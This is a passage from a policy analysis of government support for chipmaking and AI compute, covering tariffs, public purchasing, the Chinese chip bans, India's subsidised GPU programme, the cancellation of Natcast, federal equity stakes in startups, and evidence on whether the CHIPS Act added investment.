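South Korea also faces a separate case under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which deals with unfair foreign trade practices. *美 301 關稅 24 日上路，專家：對半導體產業影響有限* (TechNews, 2026) reports that the administration has relied more on this law since its "reciprocal" tariffs lost their legal basis, and used it in July to set a 10% rate for Taiwan. American officials now propose duties of up to 25% on Korean goods. *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire* (Lee, 2026) reports their complaint that two Korean companies hold more than 70% of the world market for DRAM, the main type of working memory.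 But the proposal leaves out goods that Section 232 covers, including chips (안, *반도체·車, '과잉생산' 지목됐지만 이번 관세선 빠져*, 2026). The duties would therefore fall on Korea's other exports, even though the complaint is partly about memory chips.

The US government has also not settled what counts as building in America. SK Hynix is spending $4 billion on an Indiana plant that will package high-bandwidth memory from the second half of 2029, but the government has not said how much relief packaging would earn. Lee reports that SK Hynix's subsidiary Solidigm has dropped a plan to build $45 billion of memory fabs in New York state, because SK Hynix could not get American licences to send more equipment to its plant in China, whose sales were meant to help pay for the New York fabs. SK Hynix says Solidigm is still weighing its options.

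### Military and space orders for early chips

The best-known success of public purchasing in this industry is the US government's early buying of integrated circuits. In 1962 it bought practically every one on the market, at an average price of $50, according to the economist John Tilton's 1971 history of the industry. By 1968 the average price had fallen to $2.33 and the government's share of sales to 37%. Much of the early output went into the guidance computers of the Apollo spacecraft and the Minuteman II missile, where saving weight justified a high price. Those orders gave manufacturers the experience they needed to cut costs, and the lower prices attracted commercial buyers.

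The same period allows a rough comparison between buying products and funding research. The Army funded RCA to develop "micro-modules", stacks of tiny conventional components, and the Air Force funded Westinghouse to work on "molecular electronics", but neither became the standard. Engineers at Texas Instruments and Fairchild invented the integrated circuit without a government research contract, though both companies knew that the military would pay well for smaller electronics. Although officials had funded the wrong technologies, as customers they could wait and buy whichever one worked.

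No government could repeat the 1960s programme today with ordinary military orders, because government and military buyers purchase only 1% or 2% of chips by the usual industry estimates, far too few to fill a leading-edge fab. The programme also suited chips unusually well, because the features the military wanted turned out to be useful to other buyers.

### The federal ban on certain Chinese chips

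Congress has since used purchasing rules to exclude some Chinese chipmakers. A section of the annual defence act passed in December 2022 bars federal agencies from buying electronics that contain chips from the Chinese foundry SMIC or the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC. The ban takes effect in December 2027, and agencies can keep equipment already in use. Unlike a "buy American" requirement, the ban gives American chips no preference over Taiwanese or Korean ones.

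The ban raises costs for the government and its contractors, mainly because they have to trace where chips come from and less because other chips are more expensive. A military radio could break the rule because of a power chip that costs less than a dollar, and that chip may carry the name of the company that designed it rather than SMIC, which made it. Contractors therefore have to ask their suppliers, who have to ask their own suppliers. The ban could affect more of the market than the small share the government buys, because a manufacturer that sells to both agencies and private customers may find it simpler to remove the Chinese chips from every unit. That would help non-Chinese makers of older types of chip in any country.

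### China's orders to data centres and fabs

China went further in November 2025 and required state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips, according to Duchâtel and Sel. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips, and officials review projects that are further along case by case. Data centres that use domestic chips also get benefits such as cheaper electricity, which helps make up for the chips' weaker performance. The public therefore pays for part of the performance gap, and the data centres' users bear the rest.

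Chinese fabs have received similar instructions about equipment. In December 2025 Reuters reported that companies seeking approval to build or expand a fab had to show that at least half their machines would be Chinese. Officials relaxed the requirement for advanced production lines where no Chinese machine was available. The government had not published the rule, which makes it hard for other countries to challenge at the WTO.

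A fab can learn whether a machine works only by running it in production, so a manager with a free choice has good reason to buy a proven foreign tool. A quota gives Chinese equipment makers production trials they could not otherwise get, and the customer complaints they need to improve. Duchâtel and Sel find that these companies are gaining market share but still struggle to supply reliable tools, so Chinese fabs are buying many second-hand foreign machines. Export controls make it hard to tell how much of the gain in market share comes from the quota, because fabs that cannot buy the best American tools would turn to Chinese ones even without it.

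A bad machine also raises costs for buyers further down the supply chain. If a domestic etching tool spoils one wafer in ten, the fab has to charge more for its chips, and the data centres that must buy those chips pay the higher price. When a government protects several stages of production at once, these costs add up.

### Britain's promise to buy AI hardware

In November 2025 the British government promised to spend up to £100 million as the first customer for British AI hardware companies. It would buy their chips for running AI models, but would pay only if the chips met a set performance standard. Ministers compared the plan with the advance orders for Covid vaccines.

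Such promises work best when the product is nearly ready, as an earlier vaccine scheme shows. In 2009 five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to top up the price of pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries, and manufacturers later supplied hundreds of millions of doses. But the vaccines were already close to approval, so the pledge mainly led companies to build capacity. A British startup with only a design on paper still has to persuade investors to fund its first chip.

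The £100 million is also a small sum. At $30,000 each, it would buy about 4,400 processors, while a single large AI data centre may hold more than 100,000. By industry estimates, designing one chip for a recent node can cost several hundred million dollars. The promise therefore helps a chip company more as a reference than as revenue, because a private buyer may trust a chip that a government laboratory already uses. A startup with one specialised chip made on a cheaper, older node would gain the most.

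### The debate on a European preference

As it revises its 2022 Chips Act, the European Union has been debating whether to favour European suppliers. Under a "European preference", companies would get public money and major contracts only if they created a certain share of the value in the EU. Duchâtel and Sel, who support the idea, describe three ways to apply it: minimum local content, the right to pass over suppliers on which Europe depends too heavily, and environmental standards that European producers find easier to meet.

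For AI chips, they suggest starting with the EU's planned AI gigafactories, five very large public-private computing centres. Each would reserve part of its future computing capacity for European-designed hardware, giving designers a guaranteed market. They do not think Europe can or should do without Nvidia, and they warn that complicated local-content rules could drive investors to the United States. They would instead give preferential treatment to any trusted foreign supplier that invested enough in Europe.

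A chip designed in France, made by TSMC in Taiwan and packaged in Malaysia would qualify as European under the gigafactory proposal, which refers to design. Buying it would not help European fabs. A rule based on manufacturing would exclude the chip, but it would also leave the gigafactories with almost no AI chips to buy, since no European fab can make them. The choice depends on whether the EU wants know-how and profits or a supply that would survive a blockade of Taiwan.

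Europe has tried something similar on a small scale. The builders of JUPITER, a European supercomputer in Germany, reserved one of its two main sections for Rhea1, a processor that the French company SiPearl was developing with EU research money. When Germany inaugurated JUPITER in September 2025, the section with Nvidia chips was working, but SiPearl was years behind its original schedule and had not yet delivered Rhea1. The order gave SiPearl a customer but did not prevent the delay. The damage was limited because only part of the machine was reserved for Rhea1.

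### Whether guaranteed demand works better than subsidy

Supporters of guaranteed demand point out that the government pays only for output. The Wuhan foundry Hongxin spent local government money without finishing its fab, and Intel received the rest of its award without having to build anything more. A government that had promised only to buy finished chips would have lost nothing on Hongxin. Orders also give a newcomer production experience, which lowers its costs, whereas a grant can pay for machines that then stand idle.

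However, a company must spend years developing a node and building and equipping a fab before its first delivery, and lenders will advance the money only if they trust the government's promise to buy. The Intel award shows how quickly a new administration can rewrite a signed agreement. Purchase commitments therefore work better for chip designers and equipment makers, whose costs are lower, than for leading-edge foundries. Japan's Rapidus would probably not exist if the state had offered it only future orders.

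Protecting domestic suppliers risks sustaining poor products mainly when buyers cannot refuse them. In the 1960s the Pentagon set demanding specifications and let American firms compete to meet them. Britain's promise also has a performance standard, though only British companies can qualify. China's data-centre order requires buyers to use domestic chips. Competition among Chinese suppliers, such as Huawei and other chip designers, can still push them to improve. That pressure is weakest where a quota leaves buyers with a single domestic supplier, which is a real possibility for some types of chipmaking machine.

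## Support for startups and researchers, and sites for data centres

Government orders help companies that already have a product. A young AI company first needs computing power, and must rent AI chips by the hour or wait months for its own. A chip startup has to license design software, pay for a test chip and persuade a foundry to fit it into the production schedule. The American tax credit for fabs covers none of these costs, so governments support startups in other ways.

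| What the company lacks | What a government can provide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Free or subsidised hours on AI chips | IndiaAI Mission |
| Design software | Shared licences | India's ChipIN centre |
| A first test chip | Shared production runs | MOSIS in the United States |
| A place to try a new process | A shared research fab | imec in Belgium |
| Money for the years before sales | Small grants or share purchases | US Energy Department grants, xLight |

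Several of these measures spread a fixed cost over many users. A foundry prints each layer of a chip through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern, and a set of masks costs the same for one wafer as for ten thousand. If a set for an older node costs $1 million and twenty startups and university groups put their designs on the same wafer, each pays $50,000 for the masks and gets a few chips to test. The American defence research agency DARPA began funding such shared runs in 1981, through a service called MOSIS. India refunds up to half of a chip designer's development costs, capped at 150 million rupees (about $1.7 million).

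Production slots are harder to provide because governments rarely own foundries. They can make access a condition of a subsidy, as with the TSMC-led plant in Dresden, whose operator agreed to help small European companies and startups use its capacity. But that plant makes older types of chip, so a startup that needs TSMC's newest node still has to compete with Apple and Nvidia for wafers.

### How governments provide computing power

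Britain owns its main public AI computer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, and lets approved researchers use it for free. Chinese cities mostly issue vouchers that repay part of a company's bill at a commercial data centre. India asks private data centres to bid an hourly price, opens their machines to approved users at that price, and pays part of the bill.

A government that owns the machines has the most control over who uses them, but it has to replace them when they become outdated. Vouchers avoid that cost and let companies choose their supplier. When AI chips are scarce, however, vouchers add to demand without adding any chips, so data centres may charge more.

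| Programme | Size | Price to the user | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|
| IndiaAI Mission | More than 38,000 AI chips | About 65 rupees ($0.72) an hour on average | Startups, small firms, researchers, public bodies |
| EU AI factories | 19 sites chosen by October 2025 | Free for startups' and small firms' innovation projects | European companies and researchers |
| US National AI Research Resource (pilot) | Time on government and company machines | Free | Researchers and teachers, and small firms that hold federal grants |
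| Britain's AI Research Resource | 5,448 Nvidia chips in Bristol and about 1,000 Intel chips in Cambridge | Free | Researchers and some small firms |
| Shenzhen's vouchers | Up to 500 million yuan (about $70 million) a year | Half the commercial bill, or 40% for startups | Companies that rent compute for AI models |

The Indian figures come from a February 2026 paper by the government's press office (PIB, 2026). Dollar figures for India here assume 90 rupees to the dollar.

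Newcomers can apply for up to 5,000 chip-hours on the EU's machines (one chip-hour is the use of one AI chip for an hour), and experienced users for up to 50,000. Larger requests go through a longer review. The planned gigafactories would be far larger, with about 100,000 AI chips each, but private partners would own much of the capacity and sell it commercially.

The American pilot had supported more than 400 research teams by September 2025. A federal task force had proposed spending $2.6 billion on a full version over six years, but the pilot has relied heavily on existing government computers and on computing time donated by companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. It mainly serves universities, and a startup with private investors but no federal grant would not normally qualify.

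In China, vouchers have also helped the owners of empty data centres. *MIT Technology Review* reported in March 2025 that, by Chinese media estimates, up to 80% of the country's newly built computing capacity stood idle. Local governments had encouraged construction in places with few customers, and many of the data centres were suited to training models when demand was shifting towards running them. In July 2025 Shanghai announced another 600 million yuan of computing vouchers. Vouchers make more sense when computing capacity is idle than during a shortage, if the idle machines can do the work startups want.

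### What an hour costs in India

An approved Indian user pays 92 rupees ($1.02) an hour for an H100, the Nvidia chip that preceded the H200, according to siliconindia's *IndiaAI Mission Powers Ahead with Subsidised GPUs, Indigenous Models & Skill Push*. In mid-October 2026, commercial customers elsewhere paid $2.74, and the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The Indian price is about 37% of what those customers paid. A startup that adapted an existing model on 64 H100s for a week would use 10,752 chip-hours, costing about $11,000 at the Indian price and $29,500 at $2.74 an hour.

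The subsidy accounts for less than a third of that difference. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reports that Indian data centres had already bid about 140 rupees ($1.56) an hour for the H100. Ministers told the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of parliament, that bids for all types of AI chip averaged 42% below market prices. The comparison is rough because the bids are older than the commercial rates, which change quickly. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports that H100 rents rose 22% to $3.28 in the month to 7 September.

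A low price does little for a startup that cannot get the chips. Rahul Agarwalla of the investment firm SenseAI Ventures told Business Standard (*Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip*, 2026) that free credits from cloud companies cover most startups' computing in their first year. Founders complained more about waiting three or four months for chips to arrive. If ten engineers who each cost $30,000 a year cannot work for three months because of the wait, the company loses $75,000, about four times what it saves on the subsidised week of computing.

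Yet a senior official told Business Standard in October that India had too little demand for the public programme's chips. Approvals since then support that claim. By August 2026 the government had approved 9.3 million chip-hours for 237 projects, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). The pool's 38,000 chips, running constantly, could supply that in about ten days. The total probably excludes the large allocation to Sarvam, a Bangalore company that builds language models, but even adding a full year of Sarvam's chips would bring the total to only about 14% of the pool's annual capacity.

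Startups can be short of chips even when the public pool has spare ones, because the pool often doesn't offer what they need. In *India's AI compute race* (Singh, 2026), the consultant Abhijeet Kate says that a seven-day limit on leases makes it risky to adapt a model, since the work may not finish in time. Omprakash Subbarao, who runs a research arm of the Indian Institute of Science, says that many of the chips are better suited to running models than training them, and that earlier public machines have broken down too often. The headline total also includes chips that data centres have offered but not yet installed. In 2025, they had installed only about half of the roughly 34,000 chips counted.

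The government now plans to buy five years of time on 10,000 new chips in advance and allocate it as users apply. At the rates the official quoted, 57 to 168 rupees an hour depending on the chip, that would cost between 25 billion and 74 billion rupees. The whole IndiaAI Mission has a budget of 104 billion rupees. Buying in advance gives data centres a reason to install the chips, but taxpayers will pay for any hours nobody uses.

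Officials will also let the data centres sell capacity to foreign customers at commercial rates, whereas American proposals would give domestic buyers priority in buying chips. Foreign sales keep the machines in use, but a data centre that can charge a foreign customer $2.74 has little reason to keep an H100 free for an Indian startup at $1.56. The computing time the government has bought in advance will therefore matter more when demand is high.

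### Whether to spread compute or concentrate it

India at first gave most of its computing subsidy to one company, Sarvam. The government pays 100% of the computing bill for building a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model, and 40% for other uses. Sarvam received 4,096 H100 GPUs and a subsidy of 987 million rupees, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission*. That was 88% of the 1.12 billion rupees the IndiaAI Mission had paid out, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*.

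Hari Balaji of the consultancy EY India defends this approach in Singh's article, arguing that returns to scale in advanced AI are so large that India should back a few companies. A hundred startups with 40 chips each could not train what one company can train with 4,000. Subbarao prefers a tiered system, because giving out chips first come, first served could favour institutions that already know how to write proposals. Researchers working on safety or multilingual models would get a basic amount with little paperwork. Startups whose products have public value would get an initial amount, and more if the results were good.

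The choice between concentrating chips and spreading them depends on the government's goal. If it wants an Indian language model that does not rely on a foreign company, concentration is hard to avoid. Even so, Sarvam's 4,096 chips are few compared with the 100,000 or more in a single large private data centre, so it is unlikely to match the leading American models on compute alone. Small allocations suit most Indian startups, which want to adapt or run existing models.

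The programme has since spread its help more widely, though government bodies have the largest share of projects. Of 190 approved projects in March 2026, 78 belonged to government bodies, 46 (about a quarter) to startups and small firms, and 27 to researchers, according to News On AIR's *Total of 190 projects have been approved under India AI Mission*.

Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* reports that the government may take a 1-2% stake in Sarvam in return for the compute, at a company valuation of $1.5 billion. The stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million on paper, more than the $11 million subsidy.

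### The American chip research centre

A university laboratory can make a new kind of transistor once, but a chipmaker will not adopt it until someone has made it reliably on industrial machines. Few companies will interrupt a working production line to test it, and few universities can afford the equipment. Shared research fabs provide a place to run these tests. The best known, imec in Belgium, began in 1984 entirely on public money and by 2024 got 75% of its budget from industry, according to *Trump Administration Overhauls CHIPS R&D Plans* (Zhang, 2025).

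The United States tried to build an equivalent, the National Semiconductor Technology Center. The Biden administration created a nonprofit company, Natcast, to run it, and awarded it $7.4 billion in agreements signed between 2023 and January 2025. The last of these, worth up to $6.3 billion, was a Department of Commerce award for long-term operation of the centre. Natcast signed up 200 companies and universities as members and planned three sites:

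- a centre in Albany, New York, where members could use ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, for which it had committed $825 million
- a plant in Arizona for making and packaging prototypes
- a design centre in California

In August 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick declared the agreement void and called Natcast a "slush fund" for Biden loyalists. The Justice Department concluded that Natcast broke a federal law that bars agencies from setting up a corporation to do government work unless Congress has specifically allowed it. Under the Biden administration, the Justice Department had informally advised that the plan was legal. In its letter to Natcast, the Department of Commerce (2025) also objected that the contract forced it to make payments every year, with almost no discretion.

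The complaint about discretion is partly fair, since a $7 billion public programme should answer to elected officials. But Natcast's founders wanted it to be independent so that research lasting ten or twenty years could survive changes of government. The legal problem also doesn't explain everything Commerce cancelled. Commerce could have run the centre itself and kept the three sites, but it dropped them all. Zhang's sources, mostly former officials and Natcast trustees who spoke anonymously, say the new leadership had been withholding approvals since January and wanted projects that would show results before the president's term ended.

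GAO estimated that the change cost $64.1 million in closing expenses and lost at least two years of planning. By July 2026, Commerce had spent only $507 million of the Act's $11 billion for research, mostly on government laboratories' own work. Current award recipients had received just $16.1 million.

Commerce published a new charter for the centre in April 2026 and now intends to run it directly. The law requires Commerce to involve the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation, but officials told GAO in May that they had not yet contacted any of the three. In August, Commerce's inspector general, its internal watchdog, opened an audit into whether the centre had used its money properly and met its goals (Scott, 2026, *Audit of NIST's National Semiconductor Technology Center*).

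### The government as venture capitalist

The Commerce Department is now using the research money to buy stakes in startups, as venture capital funds do. If such a fund invests $100 million in each of ten companies and eight become worthless, the other two stakes must grow fivefold in value for the fund to break even. This approach therefore requires many investments and a willingness to admit failures early.

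Commerce's first such investment was in xLight, a Californian company developing a new light source for extreme ultraviolet lithography. ASML's machines make this light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin. xLight would use a particle accelerator, which could be more powerful and might supply several machines at once. On 1 December 2025 Commerce signed a non-binding letter of intent to invest up to $150 million, according to Bloomberg's *US to Take $150 Million Stake in Chip Startup Led by Gelsinger* (2025). xLight's executive chairman is Pat Gelsinger, the former Intel chief executive who is now campaigning to extend the chip factory credit. The stake could make the government xLight's largest shareholder, according to Bowden's *Semiconductor Company xLight to Receive $150M in Federal Incentives* (2025).

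Commerce and xLight signed the final award in June 2026. xLight will build its prototype at the Albany complex, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS Incentives with xLight* (2026). Natcast had planned its shared lithography centre there, so Commerce in effect replaced a facility open to 200 members with an investment in one company. If the light source works, the whole industry could benefit, but chipmakers would still need the rest of ASML's machine.

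Public investors also face a conflict between profit and policy that private funds do not. The government might make the most from its stake in xLight by selling to a foreign buyer such as ASML, but it invested to build up American technology. If it refuses the best offer for that reason, taxpayers get a lower return.

Commerce has so far made a small number of large investments. GAO lists two other awards made in exchange for shares: $500 million to SandboxAQ, which uses AI to look for new chipmaking materials, and $250 million to I-Pulse, which is developing chips for harsh environments. SandboxAQ spun out of Google's parent company in 2022, and private investors valued it at more than $5 billion in 2025, so it could probably have raised money elsewhere. Another $2 billion would go to nine quantum computing projects. Some awards are smaller. NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization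 of CHIPS R&D Award with Diraq* (2026) describes one of $38 million to a startup that builds quantum processors from silicon. But Commerce has told applicants to ask for at least $10 million, which is far more than most new companies can use.

### What small grants achieve

The best evidence on startup support comes from much smaller grants. The US Small Business Innovation Research programme gives young companies a first grant, recently about $150,000, and winners can later apply for a second of about $1 million. Comparing winners with losers would not show whether the money helped, because officials try to choose the better companies. Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, addressed this problem by using the Energy Department's private rankings of applicants.

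Officials ranked the companies in each competition, and the budget determined how many got a grant. If there was money for three, the third and fourth companies were probably very similar, but only the third got a grant. Howell could attribute later differences to the grant by comparing companies just above and just below the cutoff across many competitions, a method called regression discontinuity. The data cover the Energy Department's offices for energy efficiency and renewables and for fossil fuels between 1995 and 2013, according to Howell's (2019) report for the department.

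*Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014), the earlier version of the study, found that a first grant raised a company's chance of getting venture capital from 10% to 19%. The grant also increased patents and revenue, with the largest effects at companies that had trouble raising money. The most likely explanation is that the grant paid for a prototype, which let investors see whether the technology worked.

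Howell reports in NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy* that the larger second grant had almost no effect beyond a small increase in patents. Nearly 40% of first-round winners never applied for it, and companies that had already found private investors were especially likely not to apply. So the second round mostly attracted companies that investors had passed over.

Santoleri and colleagues used the same method to study an EU grant programme for small companies and found similar benefits. These seem to come more from the money than from the endorsement of winning, because applicants that received an official mark of quality without funding did no better than those that received nothing.

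*Opening Up Military Innovation*, by Howell, Rathje and colleagues, compared two types of competition for US Air Force grants. It found that open calls, in which companies proposed their own ideas, led to more adoption of new technology than calls for a product the Air Force had specified. This fits the history of the integrated circuit, which came from companies outside the military's own research programmes.

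These results probably apply best to chip startups working at older nodes, where $150,000 can pay for a shared production run and some testing. That gives investors the same kind of proof as an energy prototype. At the newest nodes, it would cover only a small part of the design cost. In AI, $150,000 would rent 64 H100s for about five weeks at the October price, enough to adapt a model and show that it is useful. But investors are already eager to fund AI companies, and free cloud credits do much of what a small grant would, so the effect is likely to be smaller than in clean energy before 2013.

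The evidence gives less support to Commerce's present approach. The $150 million for xLight would pay for 1,000 first grants. If Howell's estimate held at that scale, about 90 more companies would find venture capital, though it might not hold, since the extra grants would go to weaker applicants. Some technologies, such as a particle accelerator, need one large investment that small grants could not replace. However, the benefit Howell measured came from small, early grants to companies short of money, and the $10 million minimum excludes grants that small.

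### Land, power and permits for data centres

A government can also increase the supply of compute by helping private companies build data centres. Large developers usually have less trouble raising money than finding land near high-capacity power lines, getting a grid connection, which can take years, and obtaining permits for buildings, water and backup generators. Governments can offer public land, set deadlines for permit decisions or move a project up the queue for grid connections.

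Much of this help is open only to very large projects, not to a startup whose 64 H100s use about a tenth of a megawatt. A July 2025 executive order sped up federal permits for data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, or that meet other tests such as $500 million of investment. The Energy Department also offered land at four of its sites. Britain's AI Growth Zones, which offer faster planning decisions and help with grid connections, were designed for sites that can reach 500 megawatts. In Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state, a company must normally invest $150 million to avoid sales tax on its equipment.

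Startups can still benefit indirectly, because more data centres should eventually lower rents. How soon that happens depends on who has already booked the space. Agarwalla told Business Standard that customers who commit for three years get capacity more easily, and that startups struggle to forecast their needs that far ahead. A large AI company can sign such a contract before construction begins, leaving smaller customers with whatever remains.

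The costs of a data centre fall mainly on people nearby. A utility may have to build power lines and generating plants for it, and other customers pay for them if the project never opens. In 2025 Ohio's regulators required large new data centres in one utility's area to pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, for up to twelve years, even if they use less. Requests for connections then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13, which suggests that many developers had been reserving power for projects they might not build. The rule protects households, but it also favours companies that can afford a twelve-year commitment.

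Residents get fairly little from a large data centre, which may employ only about 50 people once construction ends, although the property tax can be substantial. On 3 November 2026 voters in ten American states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, by CNBC's count, and sided against the developers in nearly all of them. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. The results show that quick federal permits cannot guarantee a site, but they don't measure national opinion, because such measures tend to reach the ballot where opposition is already strong.

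Local limits are likely to hurt small customers more than large ones. A company planning a 500-megawatt site can look in another state or abroad, pay for its own power plant, or bid for federal land, where local zoning rules have less force. A startup that rents compute has none of these options and will pay more if the votes slow construction.

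## How much new capacity public support has added

A subsidy adds capacity only when a company builds something it would not have built without the money. Additionality is the share of supported investment that meets this condition. Researchers cannot observe what companies would have done without the subsidy, so they estimate it, for example from the companies' earlier plans or from what happened in similar places without subsidised plants.

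### What an extra dollar of investment costs

Suppose a government pays a 35% tax credit on $100 billion of fabs, and companies would have built $60 billion of them anyway. The credit costs $35 billion and leads to $40 billion of extra investment, so each extra dollar costs the public about 88 cents. In general,

public cost per extra dollar = subsidy rate / additionality

| Share that companies would have built anyway | Additionality | Public cost per extra dollar, at a 35% rate |
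|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $0.35 |
| 50% | 50% | $0.70 |
| 60% | 40% | $0.88 |
| 80% | 20% | $1.75 |

If less than 35% of the investment that receives the American credit happens because of it, the public pays more than a dollar for each extra dollar of investment. The credit carries this risk because it goes to every project that qualifies.

The chip industry's own forecasts imply that a fairly large share of new American capacity would not be built without subsidies. In 2020 the Semiconductor Industry Association and the Boston Consulting Group predicted that $50 billion of incentives would lead companies to build 19 large American fabs in ten years, about twice as many as without the incentives. In 2024 they predicted that American capacity would triple between 2022 and 2032, reaching 14% of the world total, compared with 8% without the CHIPS Act. If world capacity is the same in both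 cases, about 64% of the new American capacity is due to the act, and a 35% credit costs about 55 cents per extra dollar of investment. The association lobbies for the subsidies, so these forecasts probably overestimate their effect.

A new fab can also add capacity in one country without adding to the world's total. If TSMC builds in Arizona instead of Taiwan, the United States gains some protection against a blockade of Taiwan, but the global supply of chips does not increase.

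### Announced, under construction and producing

박 reports that since the CHIPS Act passed, companies have announced more than 160 chip projects in 30 states, worth over $825 billion. This total counts planned spending, some of it not expected until the 2030s, and includes some projects that predate the law. Companies also have a reason to promise large sums, because the president is threatening tariffs on those that don't build in America.

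TSMC's pledge alone equals nearly a third of the total. It has grown from $12 billion in 2020 to $265 billion, according to TSMC. President Trump put it at $365 billion at a ceremony in Phoenix on 4 December, but the company corrected the figure, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). Wu and Liu estimate in *Where the CHIPS Fall*, a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, that TSMC and Intel have so far carried out less than a quarter of their roughly $300 billion in commitments in the county around Phoenix.

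| Plant | Chips | First production date planned | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first fab | 4-nanometre | 2024 | Producing since late 2024 |
| Intel Arizona, Fab 52 | Intel's 18A node, roughly 2-nanometre | 2024 | Producing since late 2025 |
| Samsung Taylor, Texas | 2-nanometre (originally 4) | Second half of 2024 | Trial runs due this month |
| TSMC Arizona, second fab | 3-nanometre | 2026 | Built, with production due in the second half of 2027 |
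| Micron Idaho, first new fab | Memory | Second half of the 2020s | Under construction, with first wafers due in 2027 |
| TSMC Arizona, third fab | 2-nanometre and below | End of the decade | Under construction |
| Intel Ohio, first fab | Advanced logic | 2025 | Under construction, with a start due in 2030 or 2031 |

TSMC's first Arizona fab is the clearest success. Its yields, the share of chips that work, are comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona*. Apple says the fab will make more than 100 million chips for Apple products in 2026. *台積電亞利桑那廠營運規模擴大 第二季營收突破400億元* (何, 2026) reports that the fab had second-quarter revenue of over NT$40 billion (about $1.3 billion), roughly 3% of TSMC's total, and a profit of a little under NT$19 billion. But some of its AI chips still go back to Taiwan for packaging, so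 a blockade of Taiwan would stop them too. TSMC started early work on its first Arizona packaging plant only this year.

Much of the work on a fab remains after its building is finished, as TSMC's second Arizona fab shows. TSMC (2022) planned to start production there in 2026. It later moved the date to 2028, then brought it forward to the second half of 2027 because American customers wanted the chips sooner, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026). Builders completed the structure in 2025, but TSMC planned to begin moving in machines only in the last quarter of 2026, according to Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026). Engineers then have to get the line to make good chips consistently, and customers have to test their designs on it. If TSMC completes all the fabs it has announced, Arizona will have about 30% of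 the company's capacity at 2 nanometres and below. The fifth of those fabs, where work began on 4 December, has no public production date.

Samsung announced its plant in Taylor, Texas, in 2021, but slowed the work when it could not find enough customers. In July 2025 it won a $16.5 billion contract to make Tesla's AI chips, which gave it a reason to install machines. Wang (2026), in *Samsung's Texas fab may begin trial runs in December*, expects trial runs in the second half of December. EconoTimes' *Samsung Sets Taylor Fab 1 Start by End of 2026* (2026) puts full-scale production in early 2027.

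Micron plans to invest about $50 billion in Idaho and $100 billion in New York, and to raise the American share of advanced memory production from under 2% to about 10% by 2035, according to Mills (2026), in *CHIPS Act Funding Hits $1.5B Intel Ohio Milestone*. It began building in New York in January 2026, about two years later than first planned, and expects no chips from there until around 2030. The Idaho fab could help ease the current memory shortage towards its end, but the New York fabs will start production too late to help.

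Intel's Ohio site has the longest delay. The company now plans to finish the first factory there in 2030 and the second in 2031 (EconoTimes, *Steelwork Advances at Intel’s Ohio Site as Fab Operations Target 2030–31*, 2026). Intel told a local public radio station that it adjusts the timetable to customer demand (Vugrincic, *Slow progress continues at Intel's New Albany semiconductor fab*, 2026).

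### Whether the subsidies caused the investment

The timing does not settle whether TSMC would have built in Arizona without subsidies. It announced its first fab there in May 2020, two years before Congress passed the CHIPS Act, which suggests that it would have. But federal officials were already negotiating with chipmakers, and senators introduced the first version of the subsidies a month later, so TSMC may well have been counting on them.

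The later increases are even harder to attribute. TSMC's $6.6 billion grant was for a $65 billion plan, and the company has since added $200 billion. When TSMC announced the latest $100 billion in July 2026, the government credited a trade deal with Taiwan, while chief executive C.C. Wei cited demand from American customers (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment*, 2026). The 35% tax credit must have helped too, at least for plants that can meet the deadline.

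Two studies have tried to isolate the effect of public support, and both measure jobs because employment data appear sooner than output data. In *Employment Impacts of the CHIPS Act*, Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen (2025) compared 149 American counties that already had chip plants with other high-tech counties, before and after June 2021, when the Senate passed a forerunner of the law. They found about 110 extra chip jobs per county. When they compared counties that had fabs with counties that had only other chip facilities, they found 180 extra jobs in each of 83 counties. These estimates imply national totals of 16,390 and 14,940 jobs. Verhoogen concluded in Columbia SIPA's *Faculty Spotlight* that companies "aren't simply getting money to do something they would've done anyway".

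That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. In a comment published with the study, the economist Gabriel Chodorow-Reich points out that the comparison counties had almost no chip workers to begin with, so the method does little more than measure the rise in chip employment in counties that already had chip workers. Most of that rise came between June 2021 and the signing of the law in August 2022, during the global chip shortage and more than two years before the first major awards. Chodorow-Reich also finds that chip employment in Germany followed a similar path, after removing jumps caused by statisticians reclassifying factories. In a second comment, Pinelopi Goldberg notes that the American gains had almost entirely disappeared by February 2025, partly because of layoffs at Intel.

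Chodorow-Reich suggests that the shortage created a need for more capacity somewhere, and that the law's promise of subsidies brought it to the United States. If so, the United States gained some investment it would not otherwise have had, but the study cannot show how much.

Wu and Liu compared the Phoenix area with a weighted mix of similar counties that had received no large chip investment. They found no measurable net gain in chip manufacturing jobs through the end of 2025, because Intel cut staff while TSMC hired more than 3,000 people. However, in 2025 the area had about 26,500 more jobs in construction and supplying industries than they expected from the comparison. More than half of these were construction jobs, most of which will end when the building work is finished.

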